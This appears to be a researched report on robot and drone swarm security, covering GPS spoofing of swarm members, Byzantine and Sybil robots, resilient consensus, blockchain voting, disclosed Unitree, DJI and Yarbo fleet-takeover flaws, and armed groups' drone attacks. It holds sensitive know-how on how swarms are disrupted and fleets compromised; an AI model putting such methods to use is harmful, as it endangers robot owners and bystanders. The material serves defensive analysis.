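The person who commands a swarm relies on the robots' reports, and the robots rely on each other's. If someone feeds a false position to a drone flying alone, it may get lost or crash, but the harm usually ends there. In a swarm, neighbouring drones use that position to set their own courses, so one drone with a false position can misdirect several working ones. Robots that divide up a search skip any area a teammate has reported searching, so a false report can leave that area unsearched.

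A central planner can compare every robot's report with all the others. A robot in a decentralised swarm may receive reports from only a few neighbours, so it has fewer reports to check each one against.

A swarm can receive false information from an outsider, from a member robot whose sensors have been fed false signals, or from one that is faulty or controlled by an attacker. Engineers call any member that sends false information a Byzantine robot, whatever the cause.

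### What encryption and authentication stop

Encryption scrambles messages so that only robots with the right key can read them. Authentication attaches a code that only a key holder could have computed, so a receiver can reject messages that come from strangers or were altered on the way. Together they protect the swarm from an outsider with a radio, and any swarm that works near an enemy should have both.

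*Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) notes that encryption takes computing and radio time that robots need for quick reactions. A typical digital signature is 64 bytes long, which can be longer than the position report it protects. One key shared by the whole swarm allows shorter authentication codes, but then anyone who extracts it from a captured drone can send messages in the name of all the others. If each drone has its own key, the captor can impersonate only that drone. Capture is a realistic worry, because Ukrainian investigators read images and code from Russian drones that had failed to explode after the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

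Neither method checks whether a message is true. An attacker who controls a captured drone can send false messages with a valid signature. A drone whose satellite receiver picks up fake signals can also report a false position with a valid signature, and its neighbours accept it.

### A false position that makes another drone crash

An attacker can spoof civilian GPS signals without access to the swarm's messages, because those signals carry no authentication. Yao and colleagues studied the effects of spoofing a single swarm member.

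In their example, five drones are flying to a destination and one is steering around an obstacle. A false position makes one of its neighbours appear to leave the formation. The cohesion term in the flocking rule pulls the drone after that neighbour, which in this case is towards the obstacle. The program also pushes the drone away from the obstacle, but the pull is stronger, so the drone crashes. A false position can also change a robot's speed substantially. In the earlier three-robot example, shifting C's reported position ten metres further east would raise B's eastward speed from 1.4 to 1.9 metres per second.

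The drone that receives the false signal isn't the one that crashes, so investigators may examine the wrong machine. Yao and colleagues used false GPS shifts of only 5 or 10 metres. Most spoofing detectors ignore errors that small because ordinary GPS can be equally wrong and because such errors are usually harmless to a drone flying alone.

The team built two search tools to help designers find this weakness before a flight. Each tool simulates a mission repeatedly, changing which drone gets the false position and for how long, until a different drone crashes or gets stuck. The team tested two control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm, which has also been used to fly 30 real drones, prioritizes keeping formation, while the Olfati-Saber algorithm prioritizes avoiding collisions.

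The first tool found a successful attack in 48.8% of missions that used the Vicsek algorithm and in none that used Olfati-Saber. The second tool found one in 60.2% of Vicsek missions and 86.5% of Olfati-Saber missions. A designer who used only the first tool might have concluded that the Olfati-Saber swarm was safe.

| Missions in which the second tool found an attack | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
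|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek, 5-metre shift | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Vicsek, 10-metre shift | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Olfati-Saber, 5-metre shift | 61% | 87% | 97% |
| Olfati-Saber, 10-metre shift | 75% | 99% | 100% |

These percentages count missions in which at least one attack worked. The tools could try many times, whereas a real attacker may get one attempt, so the percentages don't measure an attacker's chance of success. Larger swarms did worse, probably because more drones started in the same space and so flew closer together. Adding spare drones could therefore make a swarm easier to disrupt unless the drones also spread out.

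Yao and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the control algorithm, the swarm's route and the obstacle's position, and who can deceive one drone without affecting those around it. They had no GPS transmitter, so they changed the positions in software. The simulated drones also flew without wind and relied on GPS alone to avoid collisions. The study is good evidence that the control rules have this weakness, but nobody has shown in the field how often an attacker could exploit it.

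Comparing the drones' messages doesn't expose the attack, because every member receives the same false position, but an independent measurement might. *Range-Based Multi-Robot Integrity Monitoring For Cyberattacks and Faults* (Vijay, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect such problems using measured distances between robots. If two drones report positions 10 metres apart but measure a distance of 20, at least one position is wrong, and measurements from other drones can help show which. Ordinary GPS errors also cause mismatches, so a small false shift would still be hard to identify. Drones can avoid part of the problem by using the measured distances to keep apart. Yao and colleagues also suggest that designers allow for sensor errors when they set the weights.

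### Averages that leave out extreme values

Suppose five robots measure a pollutant and report 10, 10, 11, 12 and 100. The average is 28.6, although four of the five readings lie between 10 and 12. If the robots drop the highest and lowest readings first, the average is 11.

A false value does more damage when robots average repeatedly to reach consensus. Suppose one of five robots always reports 100, while the other four average all five values in every round. Those four hold 28.6 after one round, 42.9 after two and more than 90 after ten.

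Resilient consensus removes extreme values in every round. The designers choose *F*, the largest number of Byzantine robots they expect among any robot's neighbours. Each robot discards up to *F* values above its own and up to *F* below it, then averages the rest with its own value, without needing to know which neighbours are lying. If no more than *F* neighbours are lying, any false value that remains falls within the range of the honest ones, so it can't pull the average outside that range.

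The method needs a densely connected network, as *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) shows with an example. Twenty robots are split into two groups of ten, and each robot hears everyone in its own group and exactly one robot in the other. An enemy would have to remove ten robots to cut this network in two, yet the groups can fail to agree even when no robot is lying. If one group starts at 10, the other starts at 20 and *F* is 1, every robot discards the only outside value it hears, so the groups never agree.

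To rule out such deadlocks, the network should be (2*F* + 1)-robust. This means that in any two separate groups of robots, at least one robot hears from at least 2*F* + 1 robots outside its own group. That robot can discard at most 2*F* of their values, so it always keeps at least one. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) notes that with robustness of only 2*F*, agreement can fail.

Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, explain how demanding this is. Robustness can't exceed half the number of robots, rounded up. For 21 robots the maximum is 11, which is enough for an *F* of 5. To reach that maximum, at least 12 of the robots must all hear each other directly. No known method of checking robustness stays fast as networks grow, which is a problem for robots whose links change as they move.

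*Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) offers a simpler test. A network is safe if the number of neighbours each honest robot has is at least half the size of the swarm, rounded down, plus *F*, and if each liar tells all its neighbours the same thing. The robots can count their own neighbours and adjust their movements to keep enough of them in range. So far this has worked in simulation. But even to tolerate one liar among 100 drones, each drone would need 51 neighbours. The swarm would send 5,100 reports per round, compared with 600 when each drone tracks six others. A sparser network might also be safe, but someone would have to check it. Keeping 51 neighbours in range also conflicts with spreading out to search.

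Resilient consensus also discards honest readings. The robot that reported 100 may be the only one flying over the leak. The method suits values on which all the robots should roughly agree, such as a common heading, but it works poorly for finding something rare, which is often the swarm's purpose.

### One robot posing as many

Designers who choose a value for *F*, the number of dishonest robots a swarm should tolerate, assume that an attacker needs another machine for each one. A Sybil attack breaks this assumption because one adversary poses as many members of the group. If an attacker controls one of ten drones and invents ten more, the swarm appears to have 20 members, and the attacker has 11 of the 20 votes.

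When an attacker invents robots, their messages all come from the same transmitter. A radio signal reaches a receiver directly and through reflections from walls and the ground, and the pattern of directions depends on where the transmitter is. Two identities with the same pattern are probably one machine. Measuring directions usually takes several antennas, which are too bulky for small robots, but *Crowd Vetting* (2020) describes how a robot can imitate them by moving, for example by spinning on the spot. In *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks* (2015), Gil, Kumar and colleagues used such patterns to detect more than 96% of the false identities in tests on real quadcopters and ground robots with commercial Wi-Fi radios. *Detecting Colluding Sybil Attackers in Robotic Networks using Backscatters* (2020) describes a method that instead attaches light, battery-free tags to robots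 with a single antenna and is designed to catch attackers who work together.

Any single radio measurement can mislead, so robots must collect several. If each measurement is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 25 measurements is still wrong about 15% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. At two messages per second, collecting 101 takes about 50 seconds. *Crowd Vetting* shortens the wait by letting robots pool their judgements, although dishonest robots can then contribute judgements too.

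Ballotta and colleagues let the robots start work immediately. Each robot at first gives extra weight to its own starting value, then relies more on neighbours as it learns which ones to trust. If the extra weight fades slowly, the group takes longer to agree but ends up closer to the right value than if it fades quickly. The method doesn't need the dense network that resilient consensus does, but the radio evidence has to be right on average. The team tested it in simulated convoys of vehicles.

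Drones can also check a teammate's reports against what they see themselves. *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (Mahesh, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) simulated 2,350 missions on 70 maps of places such as offices, tunnels and caves, usually with eight drones. Each drone shares its map and announces which edge of the explored area it is heading for, so that the others go elsewhere. One compromised drone does its own work normally but invents teammates that claim unexplored areas and send made-up scans.

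Without an attacker, the team explored 99.8% of the space on the 40 main maps. Eight fake drones sending random scans reduced this to 75.1%. Offices and tunnels were affected most, with 45% and 35% left unexplored, because a few false reports can close off a whole branch. In open warehouses and forests, only 12% and 8% were left unexplored. In three-storey buildings, fake drones that reported walls across the openings between floors cut the explored share to 82.3% on average and 34.6% on the worst map. These attacks can succeed without making drones collide or lose contact. The mission ends early because the rest of the building appears to have been explored, which could be worse than an obvious failure in a search for survivors.

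Adding real drones reduced the effect of this attack. With four invented teammates, a team of four real drones explored 86.0% of the space and a team of 16 explored 98.6%, because more real drones reached the areas that the invented ones had claimed.

The defences need only the drones' own sensors and maps. In the basic defence, each drone checks a teammate's reports against what it later senses, and stops trusting that identity once it is 99% sure that more than 2% of the information is wrong. This restored exploration almost completely. But against invented drones that mixed true and false data, it left thousands of wrong cells, each a 20-centimetre cube, in every map.

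Under a stricter defence, called quarantine, a drone ignores an identity until it has seen a body at the reported position or two confirmed teammates report seeing one. An attacker can get around this by reporting a position right beside a real drone. The strictest defence therefore lets each body count for only one identity.

| Attack | Wrong cells per map, no defence | With quarantine | With one identity per body as well |
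|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 58 | 58 |
| Four invented drones that mix real and false data | 18,726 | 61 | 60 |
| Four invented drones reported beside real ones | 17,098 | 782 | 57 |
| Two compromised drones, each inventing four | 35,486 | 1,386 | Not reported |

Mahesh and colleagues think the two compromised drones defeated the quarantine by confirming each other's false reports. With no attacker present, quarantine only increased the time to explore 90% of a map from 134 to 155 seconds. An honest drone lost a teammate's trust only twice in all the missions, and each time its other honest teammates still trusted it.

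Real drones would probably make more false accusations than the simulated ones, which had exact position data and could recognise each other's bodies. A real drone whose position estimate has drifted by a metre would map walls in the wrong place and could be mistaken for a dishonest one. The compromised drone also never sent false information under its own identity, so the results don't show how well the defences handle one that does.

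### Voting robots out of the swarm

A blockchain gives robots without a leader a common record of who reported what. Each robot keeps a copy of the record, which is stored as a chain of data blocks. Every block contains a code computed from the previous block, so changing an old entry would invalidate all the later blocks. The robots can also run agreed rules on the blockchain, such as a rule for removing a member. The blockchain protects the record from tampering, but a robot can still enter a false measurement.

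Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, added a financial penalty for false estimates. A robot deposits digital tokens to submit an estimate and gets a reward if the estimate is close to the swarm's average. Robots that keep submitting outliers run out of tokens and can no longer take part. According to Robohub's 2023 article of the same title, this worked with both real and simulated robots, without human intervention.

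In *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024), robots trained a shared model and earned tokens for valid contributions. "Smart" Byzantine robots, which lied only moderately, consistently gained more tokens than the honest ones, especially when there were at least three of them. Once they held most of the tokens, they could have changed their behaviour and manipulated the model together.

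*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence against such robots. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that makes decisions by voting under rules stored on a blockchain. Small wheeled robots drove around an arena and had to agree on the share of floor tiles that were white, which was 25%. New robots could join during the task, and some of them were Byzantine.

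The simplest dishonest robots always reported 0%. More sophisticated ones exploited a published rule that accepted any estimate within 10 percentage points of the current average. They reported about 9 points below the average, with a little random variation so that their reports didn't look identical. If a third of the robots do this while the others keep reporting 25%, the average settles at 20.5%. If slightly more than half do it, the honest reports end up more than 10 points from the average, and the rule starts to reject them.

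The defence replaces that published rule with a vote. About every eight minutes, each robot examines the recent estimates and can propose a removal. If enough robots agree to hold a vote, each submits a list of suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists and has at least five votes against it. Each robot can keep its method of choosing suspects private, so dishonest robots have no published threshold to stay below. In these experiments, however, all the honest robots used the same method. New robots are on probation and can't vote until they have submitted a set number of valid estimates. The team compared probation periods of one and ten estimates.

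The longer probation worked better overall. In the hardest test, the swarm began with 12 honest robots and every newcomer was Byzantine. With the short probation, the newcomers soon gained votes and used them to expel honest robots, and the Byzantine share of the swarm rose as high as 100%. With the long probation, it still rose as high as 80%, but most of the Byzantine robots couldn't vote yet, and by the end the honest robots had reduced the Byzantine share to less than a third. The experimenters added no Byzantine robots in the last 15 minutes, which made this recovery easier.

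The swarm also removed honest robots by mistake, even with the long probation. The white tiles were clustered, so a robot that had stayed in one corner could honestly submit an unusual estimate. The detection method could also flag honest robots for agreeing, because it treats three or more nearly identical estimates as a sign of collusion, and honest robots' estimates become more alike as they approach the right answer. Zakir and colleagues regard the method as a simple placeholder, but any voting system will depend heavily on how well its members identify liars.

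Probation doesn't stop a patient attacker, because a robot can report honestly ten times, gain a vote and then start lying. The experiments also limited how many robots could join, admitting them on a schedule or after a removal. An attacker who could invent identities freely would not have to wait, so a real swarm would also need something like radio signatures or identity checks when robots join.

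The small real-robot test covered only the takeover by newcomers, starting with eight robots in a one-square-metre arena and with no more than 24 active at once. The team ran each of the four combinations of liar and probation period once. The number of robots changed much as it had in simulation, but single runs can't show how often the defence fails.

Voting is also slow. The robots added a block to the record every 15 seconds at best, and a vote lasted five blocks, or at least 75 seconds. In that time a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers more than a kilometre. Robots could use the method to decide which of them may contribute to a map or a survey, but it is too slow to prevent collisions.

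### Judging robots by how they move

A hostile robot can disrupt a swarm without sending false messages. When robots spread out to watch an area, each moves away from the others so that they don't watch the same ground. A hostile member can drive towards a place it is meant to conceal from the swarm and report its position truthfully. The others then leave that place to it and don't see what happens there.

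Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025), in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, built a detector for dishonest robots in a swarm. They trained a neural network only on simulations of normal robots, so designers don't have to predict how an attacker will behave. The network estimates how likely each movement is, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. The detector flags a robot as suspect if it repeatedly makes unlikely movements.

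The team tested five hostile strategies. In one, a robot drove straight to its target. In another, it behaved normally until it had almost settled, then moved across in small steps. In a third, it sent false positions until it arrived, so the others saw one sudden jump. The detector caught at least 80% of the hostile robots of each type and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. Experiments with real robots gave similar results.

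False position reports are harder to catch when they form a believable track without jumps. *Who Went Where When on the Lunar Surface* (2026), a paper on identifying Byzantine rovers from their trajectories, notes that existing methods for combining robots' position data can reject odd measurements but don't deal with attackers who generate coherent false paths. Several Byzantine robots can also back up each other's false reports.

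Even a good detector flags many normal robots as hostile when hostile ones are rare. Suppose a swarm of 100 has one hostile member, and the detector catches 80% of hostile robots but wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. On average it will flag about five normal robots and 0.8 hostile ones, so roughly six out of seven flagged robots will be normal. A swarm that automatically expelled every suspect would usually lose more working robots to its own detector than to the attacker. Giving a suspect's reports less weight and sending another robot to check its area would be safer.

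## Shared software flaws that expose a whole fleet

Defences against robots that send false information usually rely on most of the swarm being uncompromised. An attacker who finds a flaw in software that every robot runs may be able to take over all of them, leaving no uncompromised majority to outvote the false reports.

### Why identical robots fail together

Owners tend to buy many robots of one model because that makes training and repairs cheaper. The robots then share code, suppliers and an update server, and sometimes encryption keys.

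Spare drones give little protection when one cause affects every drone, as wind did at the Melbourne light show. A flaw in shared software is worse than wind in one respect, because an attacker can choose the worst moment to exploit it.

Buying different models from one maker may not protect a fleet. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists a flaw in four robots from the Chinese company Unitree that share firmware, the built-in software that operates a machine. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), another record of the flaw, all Unitree models use firmware derived from one codebase. An owner of robot dogs and humanoids could therefore lose both to one attack.

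### The Unitree flaw of September 2025

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree robots on 20 September 2025. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that it affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. All the robots had the same built-in keys, and an attacker within Bluetooth range could get root access, which means full control of the robot's computer.

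The researchers called the flaw wormable, meaning that a compromised robot could scan for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over automatically. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot.

AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, gives a timeline of the flaw's disclosure. The researchers contacted Unitree on 14 May, and on 20 July the company indicated a fix might take years. Unitree stopped responding that month, according to IEEE Spectrum, so the researchers went public. On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. On 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates still didn't fix the flaw.

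Specialists disagreed about how easily an attack would spread. AHA! called the flaw "extremely viral" when combined with a related one, while the GCVE record says attackers can't automate attacks that use it. That rating may reflect the fact that an attacker must first get within Bluetooth range.

Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026) reports that a security team took over a Unitree G1 on stage in Shanghai in late 2025 and that the attack then spread to other robots nearby. This is an investment firm's secondhand account, so it is weak evidence. In December, according to the conference schedule of the CCC, a German hackers' association, another team presented a way to use Unitree's cloud management service to take over any internet-connected G1, without needing to be within Bluetooth range.

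### The separate flaws of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two new flaws in the EDU version of the G1 humanoid. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, says that one of them, a Bluetooth flaw, affected firmware up to version 1.5.2 and let a nearby attacker get root access without a password.

This time each robot had its own key, but Unitree's cloud service would give that key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains. Laflamme combined this error with bugs in the robot itself. He used two G1s in one room to test whether the attack could spread.

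Unitree responded much better than in 2025. In July, before Laflamme published, it added the ownership check, which blocked the attack as he had demonstrated it. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, reports that Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 for the two findings and that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), firmware released on 1 September reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

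Unitree's other robots remained vulnerable after these flaws were fixed. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes another critical flaw, published on 24 October, in recent versions of the Go2's software. OffSeq rates its severity at 9.4 out of 10 but knows of no attacks that used it.

### How far an attack could spread

Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many new robots each compromised one takes over. Nobody has measured this for real robots, but as an illustration, if each compromised robot comes within range of four vulnerable ones and succeeds half the time, it takes over two on average. The first robot takes over two, those two take over four, and after ten rounds 2,047 robots are compromised.

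If the owners have patched 60% of the robots, an average of 1.6 of the four are still vulnerable, and each infected robot infects 0.8 others on average. The outbreak then dies out after reaching about five robots on average, including the first. Patching also protects robots that haven't received the update, because fewer infected robots come near them.

In a crowded building, the same patching may not be enough:

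| Robots within range of each compromised one | None patched | 60% patched | 90% patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The last three columns show how many new robots each compromised one takes over, again at a success rate of one half. With 20 robots in range, owners would have to patch more than 90% to stop the outbreak from growing. Outbreaks spread easily in swarms because the robots stay close together and exchange messages. But an outbreak in an isolated group of ten can't reach more than ten robots, and its growth slows as fewer uncompromised robots remain.

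Laflamme's test suggests that one robot can attack the next, but it can't show how often this would work among dozens of moving robots with different firmware, some of them switched off. No public report appears to describe a robot worm spreading outside a demonstration.

Some flaws may also have no patch for owners to install. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database of robot flaws launched in December 2026 by a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference. Only 127 of its 255 robot-specific records (about 50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of the records for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have unconfirmed fixes.

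### Takeovers through the maker's servers

An attacker who gets in through the maker's server can reach many robots without spreading from one to another. In February 2026 the engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a game controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*. They had checked that he was a customer but not which robots he owned. He could view the vacuums' cameras and, as TechRadar reports, control the vacuums.

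In May Makris showed that he could take over Yarbo's yard robots, which mow lawns and clear snow. Information Age reports that they all had the same root password, and that if an owner changed it, the next update restored it. Makris could also override the safety mechanisms, which he proved by driving a mower over a journalist who had agreed to the test. Information Age puts the number of robots at more than 11,000, while WFMD, an American radio station, reports that roughly 6,000 are currently affected. According to Fox News, Yarbo has confirmed the main findings and says it has withdrawn the shared passwords.

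Larger fleets had similar problems. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher could use a digital certificate from one Shark vacuum to command others in the same cloud region. He took control of only one other vacuum, which he had bought himself. About 674,000 serial numbers gave the kind of reply linked to the command feature, so that many robots may have been exposed, though he may not have been able to control them all. In October, TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reported that Azdoufal could access 13 million conversations from what appeared to be Energize Lab's whole active fleet.

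These were home robots that don't coordinate with one another, and it was researchers who gained access. No public report appears to describe a comparable takeover of a drone fleet in 2025 or 2026. But the same flaw, a server that doesn't check who may command which robot, could just as easily occur in a service for remotely supervising inspection drones.

A central server also makes repairs faster. DroneXL (2026) reports that DJI fixed the main flaw with automatic patches on 8 and 10 February, though at least one other flaw was still open a week later. Owners of Shark robots didn't have to install anything. A fleet without a server avoids this single point of attack, but its owner may have to update every robot separately.

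### Foreign parts and software

Many of these robots come from China, and American rules already restrict Chinese components in weapons. The security argument for such rules is partly about data. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded a G1's internet traffic for ten minutes. Every five minutes, the robot sent information about its battery, joints and software to outside servers without notifying the operator. The team warns that Chinese law could give the state access to such data. The robot's cameras and microphones also streamed continuously within it, but the researchers couldn't confirm that these streams left the robot.

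Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports that Unitree says its robots work offline by default and that connected ones send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's region. The recorded traffic matches this description of the data fairly well, but it does not support the idea that owners understand what they have agreed to.

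There is also good evidence that buying from another country wouldn't remove the flaws. SharkNinja, which makes the Shark vacuums, is American. So is Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged Vision 60 is used by armed forces. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that anyone on the Vision 60's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras and steer it without logging in, and that the Spanish agency's advisory listed no fix. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to get, so a long list of known flaws doesn't prove its products are worse. He and his colleagues described the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

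Country of origin matters more for what the maker could do on purpose. A company that controls the update server can change every robot's software without finding a flaw, and its government might order it to. None of the cases above shows a maker or government doing this. Many of the components that Bondar found in Russian drones came from American companies, but there is no public evidence that the US government can switch those drones off.

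Foreign radios, flight computers and update services are a greater concern for a buyer than foreign motors, because they can receive commands. Relying on foreign motors and batteries is still a military problem, mainly because the supplier could stop selling them.

### What the defences cost

Unique keys would have prevented a single password from opening every Yarbo robot. They require the maker to create, install and record a separate key for each machine, and a unit that borrows a drone has to register it before it can join the group. The 2026 Unitree case shows that unique keys aren't enough if a server gives them away. Checking ownership on the server is probably the best value of these measures, because it costs little and would have stopped several of the attacks.

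A robot that requires signed updates rejects any software without the maker's digital signature. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains why encrypting updates is no substitute. Outsiders could obtain the key material that protected Unitree's updates, then alter an update, and the robot would still accept it. As of February 2026, nobody had publicly documented a way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge. Signing also carries risks, since anyone who steals the signing key can send malicious software to the whole fleet. It can also prevent owners from repairing a robot its maker has neglected. Mayoral-Vilches said that owners have to hack Unitree's robots to truly secure them.

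In the short term, he advises owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off. This is very easy for one robot, but it can cut off remote support and automatic updates. Yarbo at first defended its remote access as a way to give customers timely repairs, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. Updating 200 isolated robots by hand, at ten minutes each, would take about 33 hours. Isolation also can't protect the robots in a swarm from each other, because they have to exchange messages. Dividing 100 drones into five groups with separate networks would limit an outbreak to 20 drones, but the groups could no longer share what they find.

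Running different software on different drones limits how much of the fleet one flaw can disable. Suppose each of two independently written programs has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an enemy can use. If all the drones run one program, the owner has a 10% chance of losing all of them. If half the drones run each program, the chance of losing all of them falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. Splitting the fleet this way suits a mission that half the drones can complete. The owner has to pay to develop and test two programs, and both still have to use the same message format, which may also have a flaw.

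A safe stop that doesn't depend on the main computer can protect bystanders even from undiscovered flaws. On a mower, a separate circuit can cut power to the blades and wheels whatever the software does. A drone would fall if its power were cut, so it needs a second controller that can land it, and the extra weight shortens every flight. An enemy can also attack a stop that works by radio. On the Vision 60, the commands open to anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi included the emergency stop.

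## Misuse by attackers, and defence against mass drone attacks

An attacker who can't take over someone else's robots can buy drones for a few hundred dollars each. Armed groups and criminals did so on several continents in 2025 and 2026, but there is no publicly documented case of a non-state group attacking with a true swarm. In the reports that describe how the drones were controlled, a person usually steered each one.

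Most misuse needs no coordination between drones. A gang can terrorise a town with one quadcopter at a time, and fifty drones launched together may overwhelm a defence even if they do not communicate. Coordination would matter more if drones had to search a wide area together or take over targets from drones that defenders had shot down. *The Rising Threat of Non-State Actor Commercial Drone Use* (2025) uses the term "swarm-like" for attacks in which several operators coordinate but their drones communicate little. Its examples include a 2018 attack on a Russian airbase in Syria with more than a dozen commercial drones.

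### Documented attacks

JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, carried out 187 drone attacks in West Africa between 2023 and mid-November 2026. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), cites this figure from the conflict monitor ACLED. Including attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a separatist group in Mali, and its predecessors brings the total to 235 across four countries. In an early JNIM attack in September 2023, a quadcopter dropped two bombs on a rival militia, but neither exploded. By April 2026, JNIM and the FLA were filming piloted FPV drones as they dived at Russian vehicles.

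In Colombia, armed groups carried out 323 drone attacks between January and September 2026, 95% more than in the same months of 2025, according to a think tank quoted in ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026). In November, drones killed four soldiers on patrol, and days later an attack on police wounded three civilians, including a baby. Drone attacks have become common in Colombia, but figures for their number and growth differ widely. For 2025, The Guardian reports 149 attacks according to ACLED and 333 according to the defence ministry. Sky News Arabia reports that the ministry had counted 358 for 2026 by November, a much smaller rise than the think tank found.

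Estimates for Mexico differ even more. *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026), from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska, reports 221 cartel attacks from 2020 to 2025. The full study, Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues' *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (2026), relies on public information and covers only cartels that the United States classes as terrorist organisations. *Más de mil ataques con drones en México* (2026), from the Tijuana weekly Semanario ZETA, reports more than a thousand attacks.

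The cartel La Nueva Familia Michoacana dropped more than 40 explosives on several cities over 72 hours in March 2024 to drive residents out. That rate, about one every two hours, can frighten people into leaving but would not overload an air defence.

Early reports can overstate what a group has done. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, says that Islamic State fighters used nearly a dozen armed drones against the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026. ACLED was not sure the fighters had used drones at all, because some accounts described mortars and rocket-propelled grenades instead.

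States and the groups they support also use drones. In January 2024, the Iran-backed Houthis launched at least 18 one-way attack drones and three missiles at American ships in the Red Sea, according to Zachary Kallenborn and John Sullivan's *From Autonomy to Swarms* in HSToday. Lrytas' *Rusijos dronų taikinyje* (2026) reports that the London think tank IISS examined 144 drone incidents in 13 European countries from August 2024 to February 2026 and found a pattern pointing to Russia, though probably not in every case. Some of the drones reportedly took off from tankers and cargo ships. Such operations don't require a swarm if a drone only has to appear over a military base.

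### What spreads the capability and what limits it

Commercial drones have improved quickly. According to *The Rising Threat*, a drone from DJI, the largest manufacturer, could fly about one kilometre from its pilot in 2013, while two models from 2023 could fly 20 kilometres. Cartels buy from the same shops as farmers and photographers. An NCITE researcher said that buyers face fewer restrictions on drone parts than on firearms.

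Armed groups have also gained drone expertise from the war in Ukraine. An FLA spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians trained its members for 30 days outside Mali in 2023. About ten months later, the group's drone unit carried out its first one-way attacks. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) cites a CNN report that around fifteen Ukrainian specialists now work with the group, and that one coordinates operations remotely. The FLA denies direct Ukrainian involvement, and Ukraine's foreign ministry rejects accusations that it supports illegal armed groups. According to UN experts, the Islamic State has also sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African branches.

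Coordination software could spread more easily than trained people. Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare at King's College London, points out that others can copy the algorithms that divide tasks among drones once someone has written them. Open-source autopilots already provide much of the other software a swarm needs, and AI coding assistants will probably make the two easier to combine.

A group that copies software still has to adapt it to its own drones and test it, which is difficult even for Ukrainian units with expert suppliers. An underground group would have to test in secret and replace every drone it crashed. Buying or flying dozens of drones would also attract attention.

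A larger attack also needs more explosives, transport and people who can keep a secret. Operation Spiderweb took 117 operators and eighteen months of planning, and Kallenborn and Sullivan think a non-state group would find such an attack quite difficult. Dass (2026) notes in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* that small drones can't carry much, but warns that even a small attack can have a large psychological effect. Older methods can do more damage. In August 2026 a car bomb with 200 kilograms of explosives injured 11 people and damaged more than 60 homes in the Mexican town of Ojocaliente, according to the Associated Press' *Mexican drug cartels are increasingly using bomb-laden drones and improvised explosive devices* (2026).

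For now, most groups therefore have better reason to buy more piloted drones than to develop a swarm. The exception would be a group whose state sponsor gave it a finished swarm system, as Iran gave the Houthis long-range drones.

### How saturation works

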